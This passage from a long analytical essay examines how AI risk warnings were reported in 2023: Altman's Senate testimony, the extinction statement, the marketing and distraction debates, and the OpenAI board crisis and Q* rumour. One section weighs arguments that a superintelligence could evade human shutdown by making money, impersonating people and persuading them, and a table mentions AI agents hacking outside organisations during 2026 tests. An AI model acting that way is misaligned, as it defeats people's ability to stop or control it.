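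Hinton wrote on Twitter that he had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, which he said "has acted very responsibly". His case does not fit well with the charge that the warnings were marketing, because he gave up his job there before making his.

CNN's report noted that Hinton was not the first Google employee to raise an alarm and cited Blake Lemoine, although Hinton, unlike Lemoine, did not give sentience as a reason for his concern. The report did not mention Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, whose warnings about fluent falsehoods were much closer to his. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee and by then president of the messaging service Signal, complained that Hinton had not stood up for the two women when Google forced them out.

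### Altman before the Senate

Testifying to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May, Sam Altman said, "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong." He asked for a government agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke the licence of a company that ignored safety standards.

Altman did not predict extinction at the hearing, although he had an opportunity, and he would probably have said more if he had wanted to frighten the Senate. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, read out a sentence from 2015 in which Altman had said that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman gave an answer about jobs. Gary Marcus, who was testifying beside him, told the senators that Altman had still not named his worst fear.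 Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world".

The following week, Altman and two colleagues published proposals for governing superintelligence, including an international agency like the one that tries to control nuclear weapons. They wanted companies and open-source projects to remain free to build models below a high capability threshold without licences or audits.

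### Twenty-two words

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that Dan Hendrycks directed, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories declared that the world should make it a priority to reduce the "risk of extinction from AI", alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Hendrycks told Roose (2023) why the statement was so short. He wanted support from experts who shared a general concern but disagreed about particular risks or how to address them, and he thought a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. The pause letter had included such a list, and some of its signatories disagreed with much of it. Hendrycks also called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had until then voiced their fears only in private.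 The centre first sent it to a few prominent experts, including Hinton. It then reached the laboratories, where some employees also signed.

More than 350 people had signed by the first day. They included Altman, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and two senior Microsoft executives. Neither Meta's leaders nor its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, signed. Many other signatories had no AI company to promote, including the climate scientist Alan Robock, the United Nations' former senior disarmament official Angela Kane and the retired cryptographer Martin Hellman. The environmentalist Bill McKibben signed even though the subject might compete with climate change for attention. He told Fortune that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped "we might actually address one of these challenges in timely fashion".

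The statement was easy to sign because it did not explain how AI could cause extinction, how likely this was or when it might happen, and did not specify that the danger came from systems nobody had built. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center for AI Safety did refer to "advanced, future AI systems", and said it was crucial to address the harm that AI was already doing. But the headline, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", made a claim about the size of the danger, whereas the signatories had endorsed only a claim about priorities, so the organisers had made the message stronger before any reporter did.

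At least one signatory thought he had agreed to something milder. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, said on his blog a few days later that he did not believe AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which he took to mean that AI was a serious problem but no reason to panic. The headlines surprised him, but the *New York Times* headline accurately quoted the words "risk of extinction" from the statement he had signed, and Roose's first sentence said that the technology "might one day" pose such a threat.

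### Did fear sell AI?

Suspicion about the signatories' motives began the same day. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) recalled a March column in which Brian Merchant had argued that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI's power helped an executive like Altman sell it. An essay in the science magazine Undark, republished by The Wire, questioned why the people building AI were the ones raising the alarm. It suggested that doomsaying was good marketing, and that addressing a hypothetical threat required less sacrifice from the companies than addressing the harm they were already causing.

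The marketing argument depends on three claims: that warning that AI could end humanity makes the company's AI sound very powerful, that this makes customers or investors keener on it, and that the executives issued the warning for that reason.

The first claim is plausible. The signatories were worried about future systems, but most people would have expected OpenAI or one of its rivals to build them, so some of the awe those systems inspired would have extended to the company. Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" covers this effect.

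It is much less clear that the awe brought in money. Businesses don't obviously prefer software whose makers think it might lead to human extinction. Investors may think differently, and funding for generative AI did grow to $25.2 billion, nearly eight times its 2022 level. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused this growth. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted both the money and the worry. That is probably right, though the warnings may still have made a small contribution.

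Most heads of the largest technology companies played down fears of AI even though they had a great deal of it to sell, which counts against the charge that fear was marketing. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told *Wired* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that most large models run on, compared AI to a microwave oven. But a start-up has to attract researchers and investors with what it may build one day, so talk of a spectacular danger could still have helped OpenAI more than Microsoft.

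Several of the executives had issued the same warnings before they had anything to sell. In 2011, Shane Legg of DeepMind, who also signed, called AI the century's greatest risk. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI announced its existence, Altman published the sentence that Blumenthal later read out. These warnings can't have been advertisements for chatbots, but they don't show that Altman was indifferent to commerce. He also said in 2015 that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". He seems to have believed in both the danger and the opportunity from the start.

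People outside the companies can have motives too. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who used to lead Google's deep-learning team, said in a written statement for the US Senate that non-profits had a financial incentive to create phantoms. This could apply to the Center for AI Safety, whose funding the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz called opaque on the day the extinction statement was published. But a financial motive is a poor explanation for why a constitutional lawyer or a former president of Estonia would sign. Their signatures are good evidence that someone could sincerely believe the warning, but they don't show why Altman signed it.

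### Did the companies want to hold back their rivals?

Ng was more interested in regulation than in advertising. In *Existential Risk?*, a letter to readers in June 2023, Ng (2023) wrote that he struggled to see how AI could cause extinction, but that he respected Hinton and Bengio and would talk to people who might explain it to him. By October he was much blunter. He told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. According to Business Insider, he called this fear "a weapon for lobbyists". SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted him as saying that requiring licences for AI would be a "massively, colossally dumb idea" that crushed innovation, although he supported "thoughtful regulation".

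The reasoning is that a licence costs large and small companies roughly the same, so only the small ones may be unable to afford it. In his Senate statement, Ng called licensing an attempt to "pull up the ladder" behind companies that had already climbed it. He acknowledged that some people who warned of extinction were sincere.

LeCun made the same accusation at the end of October, writing on Twitter that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were lobbying to capture the regulation of the industry. His employer was the best-known American company giving away powerful language models, so it stood to lose from the rules he opposed. The objection that commercial interest discredits Altman's warning therefore applies to LeCun's reassurance too.

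Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan (2023) had no such interest in Meta's success. Lazar is a philosopher, Narayanan is a computer scientist at Princeton, and Howard had defended a short delay for GPT-2 four years earlier. They thought that people who control a technology usually do more damage with it than the technology does by itself, and that the industry leaders' proposals would give those leaders even more control. They compared the leaders to people who want to profit from bringing others fire and also be trusted as firefighters.

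Licensing could have protected OpenAI from later competitors. Altman's exemption for less capable models would have spared most start-ups at first, but they would have lost it just as they caught up. In May, the critics lacked evidence of what OpenAI asked for when its own products were at stake.

Some of that evidence appeared on 20 June, when Perrigo (2023) published *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, based on documents that *TIME* had obtained from the European Commission under freedom of information rules. The European Union was drafting its AI Act, which would put strict requirements, such as human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. Three OpenAI employees met officials in Brussels in June 2022 and said they were worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. In a seven-page paper sent that September, the company wrote, "By itself,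 GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," but acknowledged that people could put it to high-risk uses.

OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have classified AI as high-risk if people could mistake its text or pictures for human work. It argued that a separate duty to label such material would be enough. It wanted exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions for a teacher to choose from.

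The European Parliament approved its version of the law on 14 June 2023, without the amendment and without treating general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Their developers instead faced a shorter list of duties, such as assessing risks and disclosing copyrighted training material. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. Daniel Leufer, who had criticised the *Guardian*'s GPT-3 column in 2020 and now worked for the digital-rights organisation Access Now, complained that OpenAI asked politicians for regulation and boasted of its safety measures, but refused when anyone proposed making those measures the legal minimum.

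OpenAI replied that European policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the law's goal. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, so OpenAI's paper may not have decided the matter. But Altman also criticized the law in public. In May 2023 he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, then said it had no plans to leave.

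Perrigo's documents are damaging to OpenAI, but they don't quite support Ng's theory. OpenAI was asking for lighter rules, which would also have helped every other developer of general-purpose models. The burden would have fallen on companies that used such models for risky purposes, many of them smaller. The paper also predates ChatGPT and was written eight months before the extinction statement. It suggests that OpenAI accepted strict rules for systems it might build later but resisted them for systems it was already selling. That supports the critics who said talk of the future was a distraction more than it supports those who said OpenAI wanted to crush its rivals.

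### Did extinction crowd out present harms?

Emily Bender, who co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, and the sociologist Alex Hanna made this case in August 2023 in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Hanna and Bender, 2023). They listed harms from AI: wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that cheats workers out of their wages. They believed that companies' research reports steered regulators from these problems to "imaginary scenarios". As an example, they cited the voluntary promises that AI companies had made to President Biden that summer, which they considered toothless.

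Later models have undermined part of the argument in Hanna and Bender's Scientific American article. They compared language models to Magic 8 Balls, denied that they could reason, and called the idea of an all-powerful machine going rogue a fantasy. They fairly objected that nobody outside OpenAI could check whether GPT-4 solved problems absent from its training data, because the company kept the data secret, but later models have plainly solved new problems. The harms they listed do not depend on any of this, since a facial-recognition system can cause a wrongful arrest whether or not a language model can reason. Bender was still accusing companies of distracting the public in May 2026, when she told the BBC that they were saying "look over here" to hide environmental destruction and exploited labour, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate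 says* (2026).

Other critics were concerned about money and officials' time. Ng wrote that a regulator who worries about AI launching nuclear weapons is not working on privacy or competition laws, which could cost technology companies money. Shazeda Ahmed described how safety funders offered prizes of up to a million dollars, increasingly through mainstream computer science conferences. She also noted that Biden's executive order on AI, issued on 30 October 2023, invoked emergency production powers for the most advanced models but was far vaguer about known harms. An editorial in *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosophical paper *Big bang, low bar* disputes the editorial.

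Swoboda and colleagues, mostly philosophers, turned such complaints into a formal argument. Its premises are that talk of existential risk has four effects and that, if it has them, it distracts from real harm. The conclusion follows from these premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. For each supposed effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

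| Supposed effect | Swoboda and colleagues' reply |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Investment rose, but ChatGPT explains this better. |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and promote self-regulation | They are prominent because they are rich and powerful. Tobacco and energy executives dominated debates by playing risks down. |
| Companies steer public discussion towards the future | There is little evidence of a consistent pattern. Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini AI "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. |
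| Politicians write laws for future systems | Biden's order also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. |

They also rejected the second premise, because attention is not a fixed quantity. A law that makes companies test their models might reduce both discrimination and catastrophic risk, and public fear of extinction might strengthen the case for regulating AI now. They conceded that some trade-offs are real. Removing prejudice from training data, for example, may do nothing to stop a machine from pursuing the wrong aims.

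Their reply on causes is strong, since the critics mostly assumed that extinction talk had the effects they disliked. Their evidence that no distraction occurred is weaker. Google withdrew a feature that was publicly embarrassing it, which shows little about how companies handle harms that don't embarrass them. California's bills date from 2024, after a year of complaints about distraction, and politicians may have been responding to those complaints. One member of the group, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. That affiliation is worth disclosing, though it does not make the analysis wrong by the standard the group applies to everyone else.

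### Three experiments on headlines

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested part of the distraction argument on the public in 2024. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes their three online experiments with 10,800 different people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

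The researchers divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about immediate harms, another about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the result. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely this was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

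The table gives the average effect of reading the existential headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, a few effects will seem significant by chance, so they corrected for this. An asterisk marks the effects that remained significant at the 5 per cent level after the correction.

| Rating | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
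| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. Five of the six figures in the other rows are also rises, although only one is statistically significant. Clear falls would have suggested that the headlines distracted people from immediate harm. The one fall, of 0.42 in the second experiment, is about a twentieth of the scale. It just missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger third experiment. The study's title slightly overstates these mixed results, but they clearly count against the idea that frightened readers stop caring about bias or lost jobs.

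Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen. The Center for AI Safety had cited a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. Evidently people can agree with such a statement and still consider other dangers more pressing. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign groups and a think tank, similarly found that campaign messages about extinction were less effective at moving people to act than messages about jobs, relationships and mental health.

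But Hoes and Gilardi gave each reader an extra set of stories, whereas a newspaper has limited space. An editor who puts extinction on the front page may leave out a story about a wrongful arrest, and readers who never see that story can't worry about it. The experiments do not measure this effect, how legislators spend their time, or what foundations fund. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, likewise accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but considers the effect on institutions an open question. Ahmed cared most about the institutional part of the charge. Bristow and colleagues report that safety researchers dispute her starting point, that their field takes resources from others.

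### Whether the warning was true

The charge that fear was marketing does not settle whether AI could cause human extinction. A company that sells burglar alarms benefits from fear of burglary, but burglaries still happen. A bad motive is a reason to look for evidence elsewhere. The critics also had arguments about the danger itself.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan thought a "rogue human" with AI's help would become dangerous much sooner than a rogue AI. Narayanan later developed a broader position with his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), they regard AI as a "normal" technology like electricity, and criticise both utopian and dystopian predictions for treating it like a separate species.

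Swoboda and colleagues examine a related argument, that AI endangers humanity only in combination with human failings such as recklessness or greed, so addressing those failings is enough. They accept that this would prevent many disasters. But they argue that if careless delegation to a machine also counts as a human failing, every technological accident involves one, and the advice becomes empty. Someone would still have to study how an AI might escape control to know which failings matter most.

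Another common argument is that people would have many chances to stop a dangerous AI, because it would need chips and electricity that humans supply, and someone would have to give it access to weapons. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence is by definition better than people at planning and persuasion, so it could get past these obstacles by making money on financial markets, impersonating humans and persuading people. Their reply is convincing for the superintelligence Bostrom defined, but less so for an AI that is brilliant at some things and poor at others, which people might well catch in time.

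The safest time to intervene is before anyone builds such a machine. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one", and few people had more control over that decision than Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. Whittaker told the *Guardian* that people in their position could pause AI if they wanted to, and Lazar, Howard and Narayanan wrote that leaders who thought the danger was close should shut down their data centres. The executives could answer that the danger was not yet close, and that if one company stopped alone its competitors would carry on, so governments had to impose rules on every company. That answer was less persuasive from Altman because OpenAI had spent the previous year asking Brussels for looser rules on the models it already sold.

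## OpenAI's board crisis and the Q* rumour, November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 and agreed to take him back on 21 November. The next day Reuters reported that, shortly before the dismissal, researchers at the company had warned the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. The discovery was an algorithm called Q* (pronounced "Q star") that could do school mathematics. Within days, people online were speculating that OpenAI had secretly built AGI and that the board had dismissed Altman because of it.

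The directors have since given their reasons in interviews and under oath, and these mostly concern whether they could believe what Altman told them.

### Five days in November

A non-profit board controlled OpenAI's business, and most of the directors held no shares in it. The board's members were Altman, chairman Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University.

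In its announcement of 17 November, OpenAI (2023) wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered the board in doing its job. It gave no example of what Altman had said or concealed. The board also removed Brockman as chairman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

The directors told their own staff little more. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, and said they would leave otherwise. More than 700 employees signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft, including Sutskever, who had helped organise the dismissal.

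Emmett Shear, who replaced Murati as interim chief executive, asked about the board's reasoning before he took the job. On 20 November, two days before the public heard of Q*, Shear (2023) wrote on Twitter that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". He did not say what the reason was, so the public still had no example of the dishonesty the board had accused Altman of.

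### Three versions of one report

Reuters had two unnamed sources. Its reporters had not seen the researchers' letter, could not verify what Q* could do, and got no reply from the staff who had supposedly written it. Reuters stated all of this in the article, but also revised it at least twice. NDTV carried what seems to be the earliest version. The next, *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (Tong, Dastin and Hu, 2023), was more cautious, and the fullest version, published under the same title (Reuters, 2023), was more cautious still.

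| | Earliest version | Second version | Fullest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part played by the letter and Q* | "a catalyst that caused the board to oust Altman" | "a key development ahead of" his removal | "key developments before" his removal |
| What Murati told staff, according to a source | A letter about Q* precipitated the board's actions | Someone had sent the board a letter before that weekend | The project and a letter to the board existed |
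| What some staff hoped Q* would lead to | Superintelligence, "also known as" AGI | The same | AGI |
| What Altman believed was in sight | Not mentioned | AGI | "major advances" |

Reuters thus withdrew its claim that the letter had caused the dismissal and stopped treating AGI and superintelligence as the same thing. But all three versions began with a discovery that could threaten humanity and described the letter as one factor in a longer list of grievances. The fullest version added that the board was worried about OpenAI selling new technology before it understood the consequences.

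The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI* (2023) soon gave a different account. A person familiar with the matter told the site that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the dismissal. An OpenAI spokesperson said Murati had only told employees what the media were reporting and had not commented on its accuracy. Two people who knew the board's thinking told The Messenger that no letter had arrived and that it was unclear whether anyone had written one, according to AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023).

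These denials were mostly anonymous too, so they don't prove there was no letter. Some researchers may have written one that never reached the directors. The evidence for the project itself is much stronger. Two people familiar with it told *The Atlantic* that OpenAI had applied the algorithm to mathematical problems, but they doubted it was impressive enough to cause existential dread.

### Why school mathematics interested researchers

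The Information, a technology news site, had reported that the Q\* model could solve problems "that it hadn't seen before", according to Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q\* project*. A program that solves a word problem has to work out which sums to do and in what order, while a calculator only carries out the sum that someone types in. The excitement about Q\* nevertheless seemed absurd to many readers, because a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any schoolchild.

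Ordinary language models were bad at this because one wrong step usually ruins everything after it. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right nine times out of ten, independently of the others. (These numbers are invented.) The chance of a correct solution is

$$0.9^{10}\approx 0.35.$$

If the model makes ten separate attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is

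$$1-(1-0.35)^{10}\approx 0.99.$$

A developer who can reliably pick out the correct answer from a model's several attempts can improve results by using more computing power. Mathematics suits this approach because people can check the answers. In May 2023, OpenAI published research on training a second network to evaluate a model's solutions line by line. OpenAI did not explain how Q* worked, but Reuters' source said it needed "vast computing resources", which would fit such a method.

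Press reports in 2024 linked Q* to a project that OpenAI had renamed Strawberry, and through it to o1, which the company released that September. OpenAI had trained o1 to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, and to try another approach when one failed. Other laboratories soon built similar "reasoning models", which went far beyond school mathematics. The researchers who were optimistic about Q* in 2023 were therefore right, not the commentators who dismissed it because a child could do the same problems.

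The existence of Q* did not show that OpenAI had a hidden AGI. The staff who called it a possible breakthrough were making a forecast, and a method can be the start of something important while the program that uses it is still weak. People who believed the rumour treated the forecast as a description of something OpenAI already had. The rumour was also harder to refute because the project was real, so each confirmation that Q* existed seemed to support the rest of the story.

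### "Achieved internally"

The idea that OpenAI was hiding an AGI predated the Q* reports, and Altman had joked about it himself. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally* recounts that a Twitter user called Jimmy Apples wrote "AGI has been achieved internally" on 18 September 2023. Altman posted the same sentence on 26 September in a Reddit forum about the singularity, the supposed moment when technological progress escapes human control. Cuthbertson (2023) reports in *ChatGPT boss says he's created human-level AI, then says he's 'just memeing'* that Altman then backtracked. His edit, which DailyAI quotes, told readers that they had "no chill" and that OpenAI would not announce AGI in a Reddit comment.

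People who had seen the original tweet recognised the joke. But Altman ran the company that was said to be hiding the machine, and outsiders could not check. The Algorithmic Bridge called the sentence untrue, then asked, "Or has it?"

In an interview with the *Financial Times* that November, Altman said that ChatGPT and the company's other offerings were not really its products. He called them channels into "our one single product, which is intelligence, magic intelligence in the sky", in a passage that Today in the Markets reposted. He was talking about business strategy, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's big goal is "magic intelligence in the sky"* reports that he was also hoping for more money from Microsoft. The remark was sales talk, not a warning, but it comes closer to the god-in-a-box framing than anything the directors are known to have said.

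The day before his dismissal, Altman told a summit in San Francisco that he had been in the room four times when OpenAI pushed back "the veil of ignorance", most recently in the past couple of weeks. Reuters ended its story with this quotation and the sentence "A day later, the board fired Altman." Both facts are correct, but placing them together suggests a connection, and the article gave no evidence of one.

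Other outlets made the connection explicit. The Indian newspaper *Business Standard* ran the Reuters report under the headline *OpenAI staff warned of 'dangerous' AI tool: Sam Altman was fired next day*. Reuters had not dated the letter, and the event on the day before the firing was Altman's speech. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Board Didn't Receive A Letter About Q\** covered the denial, but also stated that the board had reportedly dismissed Altman to stop him from releasing a "humanity-threatening AI model". Reuters had not reported any plan to release Q\*. By 24 November, WinBuzzer's *Is OpenAI's Q\* AI Model a Threat to Humanity?* (2023) was discussing rumours that Q\* could break encryption and improve itself. Neither claim appears in Reuters' story.

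The rumour also appealed to people worried about AI. Synthedia, an AI newsletter, observed that "doomers" immediately took Q* as evidence that the board might have been right about Altman. They had more reason than most to be careful, because a warning nobody had read was a poor basis for defending the directors. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the rumour of a hidden AGI came back in January 2025, when Altman again had to tell excited followers to expect less.

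### What the directors said later

Toner gave her first long public account in May 2024, on a podcast transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board and misrepresented events at the company. For example, she said the directors learned about ChatGPT's launch on Twitter, and Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She had already written on social media that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work", according to Xataka On.

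By then the law firm WilmerHale had finished a review for the new board. OpenAI wrote in its summary of the findings that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust between the directors and Altman. It said the old board had acted within its powers, but hastily, without a full inquiry or letting Altman answer its concerns, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The lawyers also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) reported.

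OODA Loop (2024) noted that OpenAI never published the full review, and the company had an interest in playing down any concern about safety. But Toner, who thought the dismissal was justified, and the new leadership, which had reversed it, both denied that the board was trying to stop a piece of research. Because they disagreed about the dismissal, their agreement on this point is stronger evidence than either side's word alone.

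The most detailed evidence comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit mission. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo. He began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. He sent it in a form that would disappear because he was afraid it would leak.

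Sutskever also said that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman, which happened after several directors left. Those departures explain why he acted when he did, and a recent result in mathematics can't have been what first made him want to replace Altman.

One section of the memo contained an accusation that Altman had lied to Murati about what a colleague, Jason Kwon, thought of the DSB, the company's internal safety board. The issue was related to whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed DSB review. In May 2026, in the third week of the trial, Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The dispute therefore had some connection to safety,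 since directors who can't rely on what a chief executive tells them can't judge whether his products are safe.

The memo helps explain what the board believed, but it is weaker as proof that its claims were true. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever had not checked her accounts with the other people involved. He admitted that he had not really known whether Altman opposed the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, and said he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. He also called the board inexperienced and the process rushed.

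Murati testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). But Robertson, Lopatto and Field reported from the courtroom that she had also wanted him back, because she thought OpenAI might fall apart without him and did not trust the way the board had acted. Toner testified that a "pattern of behavior", rather than any single act, had led to the dismissal. Altman said there had been misunderstandings, and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

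The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims for that reason, Fortune (2026) reported. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* notes that the jurors never reached the merits of the case. The case also did not ask them to decide whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman.

### The directors as a joke

The Peak's newsletter *OpenAI and the Case of the Mystery Letter* joked that the affair had gone from "spicy corporate drama" to "arbiter of humanity's fate". The corporate drama was the more useful story because it was a prominent test of self-regulation by AI companies. European lawmakers were then finishing the AI Act and arguing about whether companies should regulate their most advanced models themselves, as Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2023) pointed out. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to remove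 the chief executive, but when they used it, the staff and the main investor forced them to give way within five days.

Altman later said in a podcast interview, which came up at the trial, that the board could legally fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called "its own kind of governance failure" (California Insider). That failure is worrying whether or not he had lied to anyone. In the Q* version of the story, though, the danger came from an algorithm, and readers mainly wondered how powerful it was. The answer flattered OpenAI, which is the effect critics meant when they said that fear sells AI.

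The rumour also made the directors look foolish. People who believed it could imagine that the board had panicked over a program that did school-level maths, while others saw directors who had nearly destroyed a successful company and would not say why. "What did Ilya see?" became a running joke online, implying that Sutskever had seen something frightening, but his memo was largely a collection of screenshots of other people's messages.

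Gizmodo's *'Magic Intelligence in the Sky'*, whose title echoed a phrase of Altman's, had mocked the board before the crisis. It joked that the board members, "who are definitely not Effective Altruists", would decide when OpenAI had created AGI, and that AGI "may or may not kill you". Concern about extreme risks is common among effective altruists, and the joke made the directors sound like a sect waiting for its god.

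The directors share the blame for this. If they had given one concrete example in the first week, such as how they learned about ChatGPT, reporters would have had something other than Q* to write about. Toner did not tell that story in public until six months later, though the directors may have had legal reasons for silence. According to Sutskever's recollection, when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that this could be consistent with its mission. That is a defensible view of a non-profit's duty, but it was unlikely to win over employees who had not heard what Altman was supposed to have done.

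By the time of the trial, Altman had become a target of memes too. Fortune (2026) reported that many of them used a text exchange from the week of his dismissal, in which he asked Murati whether things were "directionally good or bad" and she replied, "Sam this is very bad."

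## How warnings changed on the way to the public: the seven cases compared

Newspapers exaggerated researchers' limited warnings in some of the seven cases, but journalists made the most important change in only three or four, depending on how much one blames Reuters, rather than its unnamed sources, for the Q* story. In the others, the change came from a Google employee, the organisers of a statement, or authors who had chosen the alarming words themselves.

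| Case | What the document or speaker warned of | What the public heard | Who made the change | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | People might use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI was unsure about withholding it. | OpenAI had made an AI that was "too dangerous to release" | Headline writers, helped by OpenAI's handling of the press | Almost no known misuse of GPT-2 itself. Machine-written text is now cheap, but its power to deceive at scale is hard to measure. |
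| GPT-3 and "Stochastic Parrots", 2020–21 | Bias, misuse, energy use, and readers who see a mind behind fluent text | "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" | *Guardian* editors, and early users who posted their best results | Many people do see minds in chatbots. The claim that models only stitch words together has fared badly. |
| LaMDA, 2022 | Users may ascribe a personality to a chatbot, and someone could exploit this | Google's AI "has come to life" | Blake Lemoine, against his employer's wishes | The warning about users came true. Nobody can yet test for sentience. |
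| ChatGPT and Bing, 2022–23 | Confident false answers and, in Bing's case, odd replies in long sessions | ChatGPT is "scary good", and Bing wants to be alive | Elon Musk, headline writers, and users who published Bing's strangest replies | False answers persist. Some AI systems can now act as well as write. |
| Pause letter, Yudkowsky and Hogarth, 2023 | Loss of control over future systems and, for Yudkowsky, everyone's death | Experts want "an immediate halt to AI development"; companies are racing to build "God-like AI" | Mostly the authors, though some reporters left out the limits | No pause. AI agents hacked outside organisations during tests in 2026. Extinction is untested. |
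| Extinction statement, 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction should be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war | "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War" | The organisers, in the headline of their press release | Untested |
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | The directors could not rely on what Sam Altman told them | Researchers had found something that could threaten humanity | Unnamed sources, Reuters, then social media | Q* was real and seems to have led to reasoning models. No hidden AGI came to light. |

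### What people changed

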